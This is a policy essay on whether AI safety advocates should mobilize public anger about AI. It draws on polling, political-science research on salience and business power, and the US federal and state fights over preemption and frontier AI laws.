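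*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* cites two other studies that bear on what makes a threat from AI politically effective. Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of language models performing the most common core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for redistribution, so a personal demonstration may change attitudes that a general speech does not. Borwein and colleagues found that automation and AI did less than offshoring to win support for candidates who promised to protect workers. This gives advocates some reason to doubt that job losses from AI will produce the anger that factory closures once did.

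Neither Seismic nor the three-country team compared a message about extinction, or a call for a pause, with no message. Seismic's evidence that extinction messages fail to mobilize people therefore only suggests that people prefer other messages. An extinction message could still strongly affect a small number of people, and a test that averages everyone's preferences would probably miss that effect.

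### Reach or focus

If warnings about jobs and children attract the most people, advocates have to choose between gaining more supporters and keeping them focused on limits to frontier training. A campaign about jobs can reach a majority, but its supporters may be satisfied with retraining schemes or a tax on robots. A campaign about extinction will attract fewer people, but they are more likely to insist on those limits. In the Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of many lost jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, The Pulse of NH reported.

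That 33% is still tens of millions of adults, far more than any protest movement needs. A campaign could ignore the average voter and look for the minority who will act. Seismic tried to identify such people by sorting its respondents in the five countries into 20 groups based on their attitudes. One promising group, the "World Guardians," represents about 31 million people who tend to vote, sign petitions and follow the news. They worry about AI making decisions in war and politics, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation. Another, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites," represents about 20 million people who protest much more often than their fellow citizens. They fear for their own jobs but use AI avidly and trust it more than most people do. If Seismic is right about them, some of the best recruits for a campaign on AI risk are not hostile to AI, and a campaign that treats the technology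 itself as contemptible could drive them away.

Advocates who choose to reach more people reply that everyday concerns about AI lead to the larger concern about catastrophe. This could mean that laws that politicians pass because of everyday harms also reduce catastrophic risk, or that people who come to AI through everyday harms go on to worry about catastrophe. Whether it is honest to recruit people this way is a separate question.

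*From Catastrophic to Concrete* mainly argues that public alarm can lead to laws. Anger over teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also be useful against a system that was dangerous on a much larger scale. The researchers compare this with the way separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a lasting policy agenda called "the environment." They call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction, and admit that politicians might stop at parental controls and age limits. They don't test whether anger would lead to the broader laws. They agree with Leicht and others who advise against a movement devoted narrowly to AI safety, but argue for a broader one instead.

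The evidence that people move from one concern to the other is thin and mixed. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and again after the international summit at Bletchley Park that November. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Coverage of his death seems to have made more people curious about regulation than years of expert warnings had. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little at the same time, which the researchers treat as incidental. Some readers may have gone from one subject to the other, but search totals cannot show whether the same people searched for both.

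The three-country experiment offers more direct evidence, which points the other way. When participants explained why politicians should or should not intervene, those who had read the pessimistic statement about jobs mentioned job losses much more often than the control group. They did not more often mention other objections to AI, which apparently included security risks and harm to humanity. In Italy, these other objections became less common, by about five points. Participants could give only two arguments, so one about jobs may have displaced another, and a single reading gave them little time to develop wider worries. Still, if alarm about jobs readily spread to alarm about AI in general, the experiment should have shown some sign of it.

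Advocates might avoid part of the dilemma by talking about control instead of extinction. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans, including majorities of both parties, think the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. About as many want it to prioritize protecting workers, but loss of control is much closer to what safety advocates fear than unemployment is. Seismic did not include human control among its six themes, so its test does not show whether people would do more about it than about extinction. People can also agree on "human control" while wanting different things. One person may want a human to approve every military strike and another may want a human to review job applications, but neither position commits them to limiting the training of larger models.

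## What public pressure does to the quality of AI policy

Even when voters agree that AI should stay under human control, politicians decide what that means in law. Leicht's main objection to mobilization is that once voters care strongly about some aspect of AI, the rules politicians write depend less on AI than on whatever else is troubling the country.

### How a popular issue can become an imprecise law

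Leicht expects most voters to realize within a few years that AI matters, because AI companies will be among the most valuable in the world and new data centers will keep appearing. But he doubts voters will know what AI is doing. Its benefits are diffuse, such as slightly faster economic growth or a drug that reaches patients years after AI helped find it, while layoffs at a particular firm are much easier to notice. The dangers he worries about most may give little warning, and the many critics who think AI is a scam will not explain those dangers to voters.

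Politicians then explain the rising issue in a way that fits the message they already have, and they rarely have time to learn about an unfamiliar danger or find new allies. Bernie Sanders had fought corporate power for decades before he called for a pause, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley opposed the big technology companies before he began criticizing AI laboratories.

Once politicians blame AI to make a point about a broader problem, such as unemployment, support for AI rules depends on two things that AI policy specialists can hardly influence. One is whether blaming AI is still the best way to make that point, which depends on what else is in the news. The other is how unhappy voters are about the problem. If unemployment rises for reasons unrelated to AI, voters will blame AI anyway and want action. If the economy recovers, they may lose interest, even though AI systems have become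 no safer.

A politician who wants to show that she is standing up to corporations needs a bill that does so, whether or not it is suited to the danger from AI. Leicht cites the proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he considers so incoherent that its supporters defend it only as a way to "send a message." He therefore regards making AI a more prominent public issue as a gamble that makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

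The elections of November 2026 support the middle part of this account. An NBC exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that AI and data centers weighed heavily on the choice of more than half of voters. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. These claims are compatible if voters saw AI as part of a larger complaint. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest this in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, where they link AI to worries about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the wealthy. The elections cannot yet confirm the next step, from public pressure to bad law, and Leicht's main example of that step is a bill he thinks has almost no chance of passing.

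### Which issues to settle quietly

Lawmakers cannot make progress on some issues without public attention. Leicht's example is large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs to AI, which Congress would never pass through the quiet deals it makes on matters few voters follow. Other issues will attract attention whatever anyone does. In both cases he advises people to have ideas ready. Someone who expects a revolt over jobs might explain to populist politicians beforehand that higher corporate income taxes would be as popular as a tax on AI tokens (the units of text that models process) and better policy. AI companies could prepare an offer of generous but temporary welfare payments.

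He lists frontier safety and international treaties among the issues to keep out of public attention, because a slightly wrong law on them could be worse than none. A hurried safety law might rest on a technical detail that matters only at the time, and treaty negotiators need more flexibility than public demands usually allow. He thinks industry and safety groups could use their political spending to persuade politicians to talk about something else for a while.

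Whether frontier safety belongs on that list depends on the rule. If legislators set a licensing threshold in the wrong place, they could miss the dangerous models or drive development out of sight. But even a badly written accident-reporting requirement would give officials information they would otherwise lack, and badly written whistleblower protections would still protect some whistleblowers. Leicht's warning therefore applies much better to licensing than to reporting. It also applies to a pause. Banning larger training runs is a simple idea, but the measures Barnett says are needed to enforce a ban, from chip tracking to inspections that rival states accept, could easily be drafted badly.

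The hardest cases are issues that need careful rules but won't get them without public attention. Many advocates of mobilization think frontier safety is one of these, because they expect companies to block any regulation that the public isn't demanding. Political scientists and legal scholars have studied both how public alarm distorts regulation and how companies benefit from its absence.

### How alarm distorts regulation

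People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how this habit can spread fear through a society. A cascade usually starts with a striking event. Some people believe in the danger because others seem to, and some who doubt it stay quiet to avoid disapproval. Every public expression of fear makes the danger easier to call to mind, which persuades more people. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for those who start such cascades on purpose, including companies and officials as well as activists.

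One of their main examples is Love Canal, a waste site near Niagara Falls that made Americans much more afraid of industrial waste within a few months. By their account, scientists later found the alleged health hazards essentially unfounded, but the fear and the policies remained. Anyone who publicly doubted the accepted story would have become unpopular and had little chance of changing it alone. Young people who had not lived through the scare learned about it from a public discussion that the scare had shaped.

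Leicht describes volatile policy, whereas Kuran and Sunstein describe laws that outlast the evidence for them. But Kuran and Sunstein also say that a small shock can overturn a consensus if many people were only pretending to share it. Durability makes a badly written AI law more worrying, and it also gives advocates a reason to want a law passed before public attention moves on.

Alarm can also distort priorities. People think about risks one at a time, so governments spend heavily on dangers that have caused a scare and neglect others. Kuran and Sunstein cite estimates that American rules on steering columns and space heaters cost about $100,000 per life saved, while rules on certain carcinogens cost well over $10 million. Similarly, legislators could regulate companion chatbots strictly after a teenager's suicide but do nothing about the training of larger models.

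The article also says that campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy. For example, if global warming is serious but people who say so are treated as fanatics, those who agree will keep quiet, and nothing will happen until somebody makes the view respectable. Advocates of mobilization can make the same argument about warnings of extinction from AI. The harmful cascades in the article also mostly concern risks it treats as minor, whereas advocates and critics of mobilization both take the danger from AI seriously. The useful part of the theory for their disagreement is therefore the warning that people may become alarmed about the wrong feature of a real danger.

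Kuran and Sunstein also propose a different remedy from Leicht's. They would not restrict campaigning, but would give civil servants more protection from sudden public demands, have experts review proposed rules, and publish scientific information about risks where anyone can find it. These measures work best when scientists broadly agree on how large a risk is. AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, so a reviewer could dismiss a justified public fear as easily as an unjustified one.

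### Who benefits when nobody is watching

The strongest reply to Leicht comes from research on business lobbying. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to layoffs, but the public rarely pays attention to the rules governing them, so political parties and legislatures mostly stay out of the issue. He summarizes his findings in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012): "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

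Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) describes how business gets its way on issues that receive little public attention. Politicians defer to expertise and hand technical questions to committees that often include companies' managers or nominees. Groups with less money can win if they get the media to cover an issue, because governments respond to voters only when they think voters are watching. Similarly, according to American Affairs, Mark Smith's study of more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

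Leicht wants quiet compromises on frontier safety, but Culpepper expects companies to be strongest when negotiations are quiet. Their advantage may be even larger in AI, since they employ many of the leading experts and decide who can examine their systems. Leicht replies that supporters of regulation have money, good connections in Washington and the prospect of growing public anger, so he rejects the comparison to a few poor charities facing tobacco companies.

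Culpepper's later article partly supports him. It discusses research on Denmark, where strong trade unions also benefit from quiet politics, so it can favour any well-connected insider. But Danish unions represent workers whom employers need, and an AI safety group has no comparable leverage over an AI company.

Public attention does not guarantee a good result either. Culpepper calls populist politics "high-volume, low-content," which is close to Leicht's description of AI politics, and he notes that united companies can win even when an issue draws wide public attention. Swiss business associations helped defeat an inheritance tax in a popular vote by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. The American technology industry makes a similar case against state AI laws. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that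 Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that inconsistent rules would cost smaller businesses the most.

Culpepper and Leicht mostly answer different questions. Culpepper studies who gets the policy they want, while Leicht asks whether the resulting rule will work. A quiet deal could produce a well-drafted rule that asks too little of companies. If a noisy campaign wins a more demanding rule, that rule might still miss the danger.

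### Why blocking is easier than building

In 2025 the AI industry came close to ending most state regulation of AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules as part of President Trump's budget bill. Lawmakers later changed it to withhold federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure from states that kept regulating AI. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it.

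The moratorium's opponents had little in common. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, they included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. StateScoop reported that more than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, warned about deepfake scams and algorithmic discrimination. The governors wanted to keep their states' powers, and the country music industry wanted to stop AI from copying singers' voices. Parents whose children had died after online harms wanted companies to answer for dangerous products. AI safety advocates said the moratorium would let the AI industry escape accountability.

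Cruz tried to divide opponents of the ban on state AI laws by offering Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a shorter ban of five years, with exemptions for child safety laws and for her state's law protecting performers (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Critics said that even these laws would lose their protection if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn dropped the deal less than a day after making it, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. She told the Senate that the states had passed laws on AI while Congress had not. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Cruz voted with the majority, and the only senator to vote the other way opposed Trump's whole budget bill.

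The margin makes the victory look more secure than it was. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that only hours earlier the ban had looked as if it might survive. If Blackburn had accepted the exemptions, Cruz might have won even with public opinion much the same. The opponents also had help that a campaign for a pause would lack, because governors and attorneys general were defending their own authority. Public dislike of AI may have made it easier for them to object, but the vote does not show how much that dislike mattered.

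Like the advocates who hope for friction, Leicht thinks public attention can work well for stopping things. The ban's opponents, he writes, ranged from Nashville artists to people who fear extinction, and they only had to share a dislike of Cruz or of the ban. The American system also makes blocking easier. Supporters of a new law have to agree on a single text and normally have to get it through both chambers, with 60 votes in the Senate, and signed by the president, while opponents need to stop it at only one of these points.

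After the industry's allies failed to put a similar ban into the annual defense bill, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025, as FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) recounts. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) disputes that the president or the commission has this power. The opponents who had won in the Senate now had to fight in agencies and courts, where the votes of 99 senators counted for less.

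### Where the opponents of preemption split

Agreement became harder when Congress began drafting its own rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that combined federal rules with a three-year preemption of state laws. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

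They introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but states could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. This restriction is far narrower than the ban the Senate rejected. The bill gives governors and child safety groups most of what they wanted in 2025, and restricts states mainly in the area that matters most to people worried about catastrophe.

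Opponents of preemption now disagree about which government should handle that danger. Keith reported on a panel in December 2026 where Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said states should keep authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still rejected the bill's preemption clause, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, wanted Congress to find the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally.

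The Democrats who won both chambers of Congress in November disagree about more than preemption. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, they all want guardrails but differ over licensing, liability, taxes and whether AI companies should need a federal charter like a bank's. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes an earlier split between Democrats who wanted a populist message about workers, billionaires and data centers and those who preferred to be friendlier to innovation. Irwin and colleagues expect pressure for results before 2028 to deepen such divisions, because the Democrats who won are so different from one another.

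Leicht fears that public anger will lead to bad laws, while Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, worries that it will lead to none. He points to Congress's anger at social media companies, which lasted about four years from 2018. Congress summoned Mark Zuckerberg, heard from a whistleblower with tens of thousands of pages of documents and produced a 450-page report on antitrust. The only result in federal law was a ban on TikTok that nobody enforced. Newton blames this partly on the lack of a coherent goal, since lawmakers never agreed on what would make social media safe.

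Anger at social media did have effects outside Congress. Juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico held platforms responsible for addictive design, and state attorneys general won a settlement from Meta worth about $17 billion, along with some limits on teenagers' use that Congress had failed to pass. This is encouraging for people who want AI companies to pay for harm they have already caused, but less so for advocates who fear extinction, because they need rules that prevent the harm.

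Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act is a better test of whether pressure makes rules less precise. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that after the election she was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. The new version would also require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI systems with little human involvement. These changes make the bill stricter and aim it more directly at what safety researchers fear, which is the opposite of what Leicht predicts. They may also make it harder to pass. Obernolte has not agreed to them, and the Democrats, with 56 Senate seats, need Republican votes to reach 60 and probably need Trump's signature.

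### What the state laws suggest

States have passed AI laws while Congress argued, and two of those laws deal directly with catastrophic risk. Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The new law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require the yearly outside audits in the vetoed bill. Encode, the youth group that Leicht holds up as a model, was among its sponsors, and Anthropic endorsed it. The new law attracted much less attention outside the industry than the vetoed bill, on which Elon Musk and Nancy Pelosi had taken opposite sides.

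New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to make the bill resemble California's law, and accused her in a headline of gutting it. The version she signed requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, but it lacks the ban on releasing dangerous models.

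The New York and California laws are both fairly precise, and neither limits the training of larger models. Leicht can argue that careful compromise was possible while few people were watching. But the strictest requirements also disappeared during negotiations that the public barely noticed, as one would expect from Culpepper's research. Google searches for AI regulation rose only after New York's legislature had voted and shortly before California's did.

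State laws on other AI harms show that industry pressure does not always succeed. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it, Broadband Breakfast reported. In Colorado, by contrast, legislators replaced a 2024 law on AI discrimination while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it in court. The new law relies mainly on notices, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements." In Utah, Fiefia withdrew his bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports much as California does, but he intends to reintroduce it.

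These cases cannot show whether public attention improves or damages AI law. California's two bills differed in content as well as in publicity, so Newsom may have signed the second because it required less. No state has yet passed a frontier AI law that large numbers of voters were demanding, so there is no such law to compare with those passed with little public attention. That may change in 2027, when Democrats will hold 30 governorships and many new legislators will have promised to act on AI.

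### Using the threat of populism

Leicht recommends a third option besides stirring up the public and avoiding it, in which safety advocates use the prospect of public anger to get a careful agreement now. He tells companies that if they resist all regulation, they may gain a few months of freedom and then face much harsher rules. The safety experts they could bargain with today do not want to destroy the industry, but those experts may feel forced to turn to populists who might not mind destroying it.

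A company has to compare the cost of a compromise with the cost of the law it fears. If the populist law would cost ten times as much, the company should accept the compromise when doing so lowers the chance of that law by more than ten percentage points. A high chance of harsh regulation is not enough by itself to justify a compromise. If a compromise would only lower that chance from 50% to 45%, the company does better to save its money and fight.

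Safety advocates therefore have to offer companies some protection, and they cannot promise that unions, parents or opponents of data centers will be satisfied. Preemption could provide part of that protection by stopping states from adding more rules, which helps explain why it keeps reappearing in federal bills. But as the populists gain power, their allies in Congress become less willing to offer it. After the election, Trahan turned the preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act into a minimum standard that states could exceed. Companies would still have to follow the federal rules but would get much less in return. Leicht could cite this as a result of waiting too long to compromise.

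The strategy also depends on someone making the threat believable. Leicht says public anger is coming anyway, so safety advocates can point to it without adding to it, which would make mobilization largely unnecessary for this purpose. If he is wrong, the threat comes partly from the campaigning he advises against, and a safety group that bargains quietly benefits from work it would not do itself.

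A threat can also help by dividing an industry. According to Culpepper, large British banks stopped defending their common interests after the financial crisis, and each concentrated on its own problems, once it became clear that David Cameron's government would force them to restructure. AI companies differ in how much they would lose from audits, liability or limits on training, so a serious threat might lead some of them to accept rules that their rivals oppose. Anthropic had already endorsed California's law while much of the technology industry opposed it, although Anthropic would have had to change little to comply, since it was already publishing its own safety plans.

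## Who steers public anger once it exists

Safety advocates who help organize public anger may not be able to control it. More popular causes can take over a movement's goals, which is called movement capture. Political parties can turn the issue into another partisan dispute, or the public can lose interest before anything changes.

### Capture by more popular causes

Leicht's argument about capture starts from the claim that a movement's members commit to a vague idea and a few specific demands, and judge the movement by its progress on those demands. If leaders change the demands, members can feel betrayed and the movement may split. But safety policy has to change often because the technology does. The right rule may depend on how good Chinese models are, or on whether companies gain more from using extra computing power to train a model or to run it. A movement built around a pause at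 the level of GPT-4, or around a training limit of 10^25 computing operations, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand.

He compares this with Brexit. The campaign to leave the European Union did very well because a single policy united people who disliked the EU for many different reasons. He argues that nobody could have led those people to another issue, citing the weak results of the UK Independence Party (UKIP) in the years after the referendum. AI safety has no demand on that scale. Its usual requests, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections, are too modest to rally mass support.

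Later events in Britain complicate the comparison. Nigel Farage, a former UKIP leader, led a new party, Reform UK, to 14% of the vote in the 2024 general election, more than UKIP had won in any general election. He campaigned mainly on immigration and accused the governing parties of wasting Brexit. A movement can evidently take up new demands if they express the same resentment. This flexibility doesn't help safety advocates much, because people who are angry at AI companies might move easily from opposing data centers to demanding taxes on billionaires, but not to demanding a new way of measuring computing power.

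Safety advocates also have trouble showing their supporters that anything has improved. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and so explain why they are moving on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht expects supporters to drift toward causes that are easier to grasp, such as discrimination, the environment or dislike of big companies.

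Some writers think the anger was never mainly about AI. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who says people see AI as speeding up existing inequality, and that "AI populism" is therefore just populism. As a remedy, it proposes that elites share the gains from AI through higher wages, shorter working weeks and perhaps part-public ownership of AI companies. Many angry voters might accept such a deal, but it would not slow frontier AI, and citizens who owned part of the companies would have a reason to want them to grow.

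Humans First, a group incubated by the Center for AI Safety, shows how a movement's goals can shift. Its letter asking Trump to approve the strongest models before release was close to what many safety researchers want. Even then, its allies had wider aims. F-NEWS's *Bannons KI-Aufstand* describes Steve Bannon, who signed the letter, as also wanting to protect American workers and children and to resist global corporations. The group then turned to data centers, and in October it published an "America First AI Policy" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Export controls on chips could slow frontier development abroad. Someone might defend visa restrictions as protection against spying, but they also suit the Trump movement's views on immigration. The group still campaigns for stronger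 rules on AI alongside these newer causes.

### Whether one lasting demand would help

PauseAI tries to choose a demand that will not go out of date. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. PauseAI's single demand is a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding treaty. The international ban on superintelligence that MIRI's leaders want would work similarly. Neither demand names a model or a computing threshold, so specialists could revise the technical rules while supporters kept asking for the same thing.

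People who support a "pause" on AI can mean different things by the word. Leicht told ChinaTalk that people who fear for their jobs want companies to stop deploying AI, and may not mind if development continues out of sight. Companies could satisfy them by keeping their best systems in-house, and still use those systems to build better ones. A call for a pause may therefore hold a coalition together only until somebody has to say what will be paused. A ban on superintelligence is clearer, because it can only mean a limit on development, but it offers less to people whose main complaint is about jobs or electricity bills.

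Da Rui and Fournes also say that the pause is a means of preventing catastrophe, and that they would support a better one if it appeared. That is sensible, but it raises Leicht's problem again, since people who joined to demand a treaty might not follow their leaders in supporting something else.

PauseAI relies on its structure to avoid drifting from its subject. National chapters have considerable freedom but must follow a charter and a code of conduct, and the global organization can withdraw their right to use the PauseAI name. PauseAI also avoids associating itself with general hostility to AI. These rules can keep the organization focused on its subject, but they can't control what the public focuses on. If a chapter's members would rather fight data centers, the global organization can expel them, but they can carry on under another name.

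### Absorption into party conflict

Climate change was once much less divisive in the United States. During his 1988 presidential campaign, George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to act on the greenhouse effect. In 2001, about 60% of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, according to McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views of Global Warming* (2011). By 2010, the figures were about 70% and 30%. Concern rose with education among Democrats but not among Republicans, which suggests that better public information would not have closed the gap.

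The political scientist Deborah Guber, in *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013), also used Gallup polls and found that party divided Americans more on global warming than on other environmental problems. She attributed this largely to signals from party leaders. Merkley and Stecula, in *Party Cues in the News* (2021), found that news coverage carried more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones, and that Republican voters became more sceptical in reaction to the Democrats. If the same is true of AI, a prominent champion such as Bernie Sanders could make a pause more popular among Democrats and less popular among Republicans, even if no Republican leader argued against it.

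Hostility to AI still crosses party lines more than concern about the climate does. Bannon and Sanders want a pause, and Senator Josh Hawley has attacked AI companies from the right. But Republican voters have also heard the opposite view from Trump, who called fears about AI safety a "hoax" and accused people who want a slowdown of conspiring to help China, according to the Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026). Several Republicans still broke with him. Mike Rogers, his chosen Senate candidate in Michigan, said AI development must slow down. In Texas, Ken Paxton promised to ban data centers on rural land and make AI companies liable for breaches of child safety. Trump's own pollster warned candidates that unqualified support for more data centers was a losing position.

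These candidates were in close races and needed voters who disliked data centers, so some may return to the president's position once the pressure eases. Democratic and Republican voters also already differ more on whether AI is developing too fast than they did on global warming in 2001, though the questions are too different for a close comparison.

Some of AI's defenders are trying to widen the partisan divide over AI. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) told readers that the group Humans First was a front for the left. It repeated a Fox News report that a Green Party chapter had organized one of the group's protests and that people at another had carried signs against the immigration authorities. Townhall uses those facts to tell Republicans that opposition to AI is a left-wing cause, though an advocate of mobilization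 might welcome them as proof of an alliance across party lines.

One defence is a separate group for each party, so that voters hear the warning from people they trust. When Humans First became a conservative organization, it announced that its progressive staff would form their own group, according to The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to both. Its new chair, Amy Kremer, then warned about the "same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump and silenced covid dissent." That may persuade Trump's supporters better than an argument about superintelligence. But it also ties AI to old party grievances, and each group may pick up more of its party's other causes, as Humans First did with visas.

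An international treaty is the demand best suited to surviving changes in technology, but it may be especially vulnerable to nationalist opposition. Before the Chinese president's visit to Washington in September 2026, efforts to draft a global agreement on restricting AI were gaining momentum. Trump ended them, saying his government rejected any "globalist scheme of control." PauseAI tries to avoid such reactions by using nonpartisan language about human freedom and self-determination, but it cannot leave out the treaty, which is what a nationalist politician would object to. Opposition to a local data center avoids this problem, but it is much further from a limit on frontier development.

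### How public attention fades

Public alarm may also pass. The economist Anthony Downs introduced the "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) to describe how this happens. At first only experts and a few interest groups worry about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve it. Next they learn what they would have to give up to solve it, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause it. Some become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue replaces it in the headlines. After that the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than before the alarm.

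Downs thought issues were most likely to go through this cycle when most people did not suffer from the problem and it could not excite them for long. He expected public concern about the environment to fade more slowly than concern about most issues, because people could see pollution, it affected almost everyone, and they could blame a few companies for it. Laws and agencies created during the period of alarm can also keep working after the public has moved on. The US Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, still operates and gives companies, campaigners and officials a reason to keep fighting over the issue.

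By Downs's criteria, some complaints about AI should last longer than others. A data center is visible for decades, and its neighbours can see who built it. The risk of extinction is invisible, and a pause would deprive many people of something they find useful. Leicht wondered in ChinaTalk whether AI is one big story or several, such as jobs and cyberattacks, that could each "die" separately. If there are several, anger about data centers could outlast interest in catastrophic risk. New incidents might revive that interest, though people can also get used to them.

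One question in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* is whether occasional political pressure lasts long enough to produce effective safeguards. According to the essay, 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real powers. But that opinion, like Americans' worries about AI, may have little effect on elections.

Da Rui and Fournes think organization can make up for this. They expect a crisis to bring a rush of participation and a brief chance to pass measures that had seemed impossible. They say only a movement built beforehand can use that chance, so experienced organizers train new ones, who train others. They cite Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having organizing experience and friends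 who were taking part. A local group that meets every week might therefore keep people involved after news coverage fades.

PauseAI is still small for the task of steering public anger. When da Rui and Fournes wrote, it had spent less than $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries, and its largest protest had drawn 300 people. Its money was due to run out in October 2026.

Party conflict can also keep an issue in public debate. American politicians still argue about climate change partly because it divides the parties and helps each rally its voters. A safety advocate might prefer such conflict to AI safety being forgotten, but it makes a law that needs votes from both parties much harder to pass.

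### Whether someone will organize the anger anyway

Mobilizers mainly reply that the anger already exists and somebody will lead it. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* says that an anti-AI movement is happening whether Leicht likes it or not, so people worried about extinction should join it and try to steer it. Otherwise, politicians and activists who care about other things would set its demands. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* likewise says that now is the best opportunity to guide popular energy.

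People outside the safety field also expect someone to take charge of public anger at AI. *Artificial Debates*, a blog essay by a writer who wants a calmer debate, predicts that an opportunistic political force will build a professional movement to ban AI. It argues that issues such as abortion and immigration became central because politicians saw an opening and organized around them. It cites a British survey in which two groups with very high levels of concern made up 45% of the population, and says these people do not need persuading and are only waiting for a movement to join. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* reported in April 2026 that some in the Trump movement were already promoting a populist AI agenda that could take advantage of such feelings.

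In his reply to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, Leicht agreed that the movement will happen either way, but he doubted that safety advocates could steer it precisely enough. They might have enough influence to help make a pause popular but too little to secure the harder parts, such as international agreement. They would then have tied their cause to a policy that did not help it. The essay's side answered that this would require safety advocates to have an oddly exact amount of influence. If they have little, they can do little damage, and "stop AI" is such an obvious slogan that others would have thought of it anyway.

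Both sides can find support in the bill proposed by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to temporarily stop data center construction. Leicht had expected a populist pause to lack export controls, but according to Sanders's summary, the bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws that protect humanity from existential risk. Safety concerns can therefore get into a populist bill. The same clause also requires countries receiving the chips to protect workers and the environment. But voters angry about jobs or electricity would lose little if Congress removed the export ban, so it is easy to bargain away.

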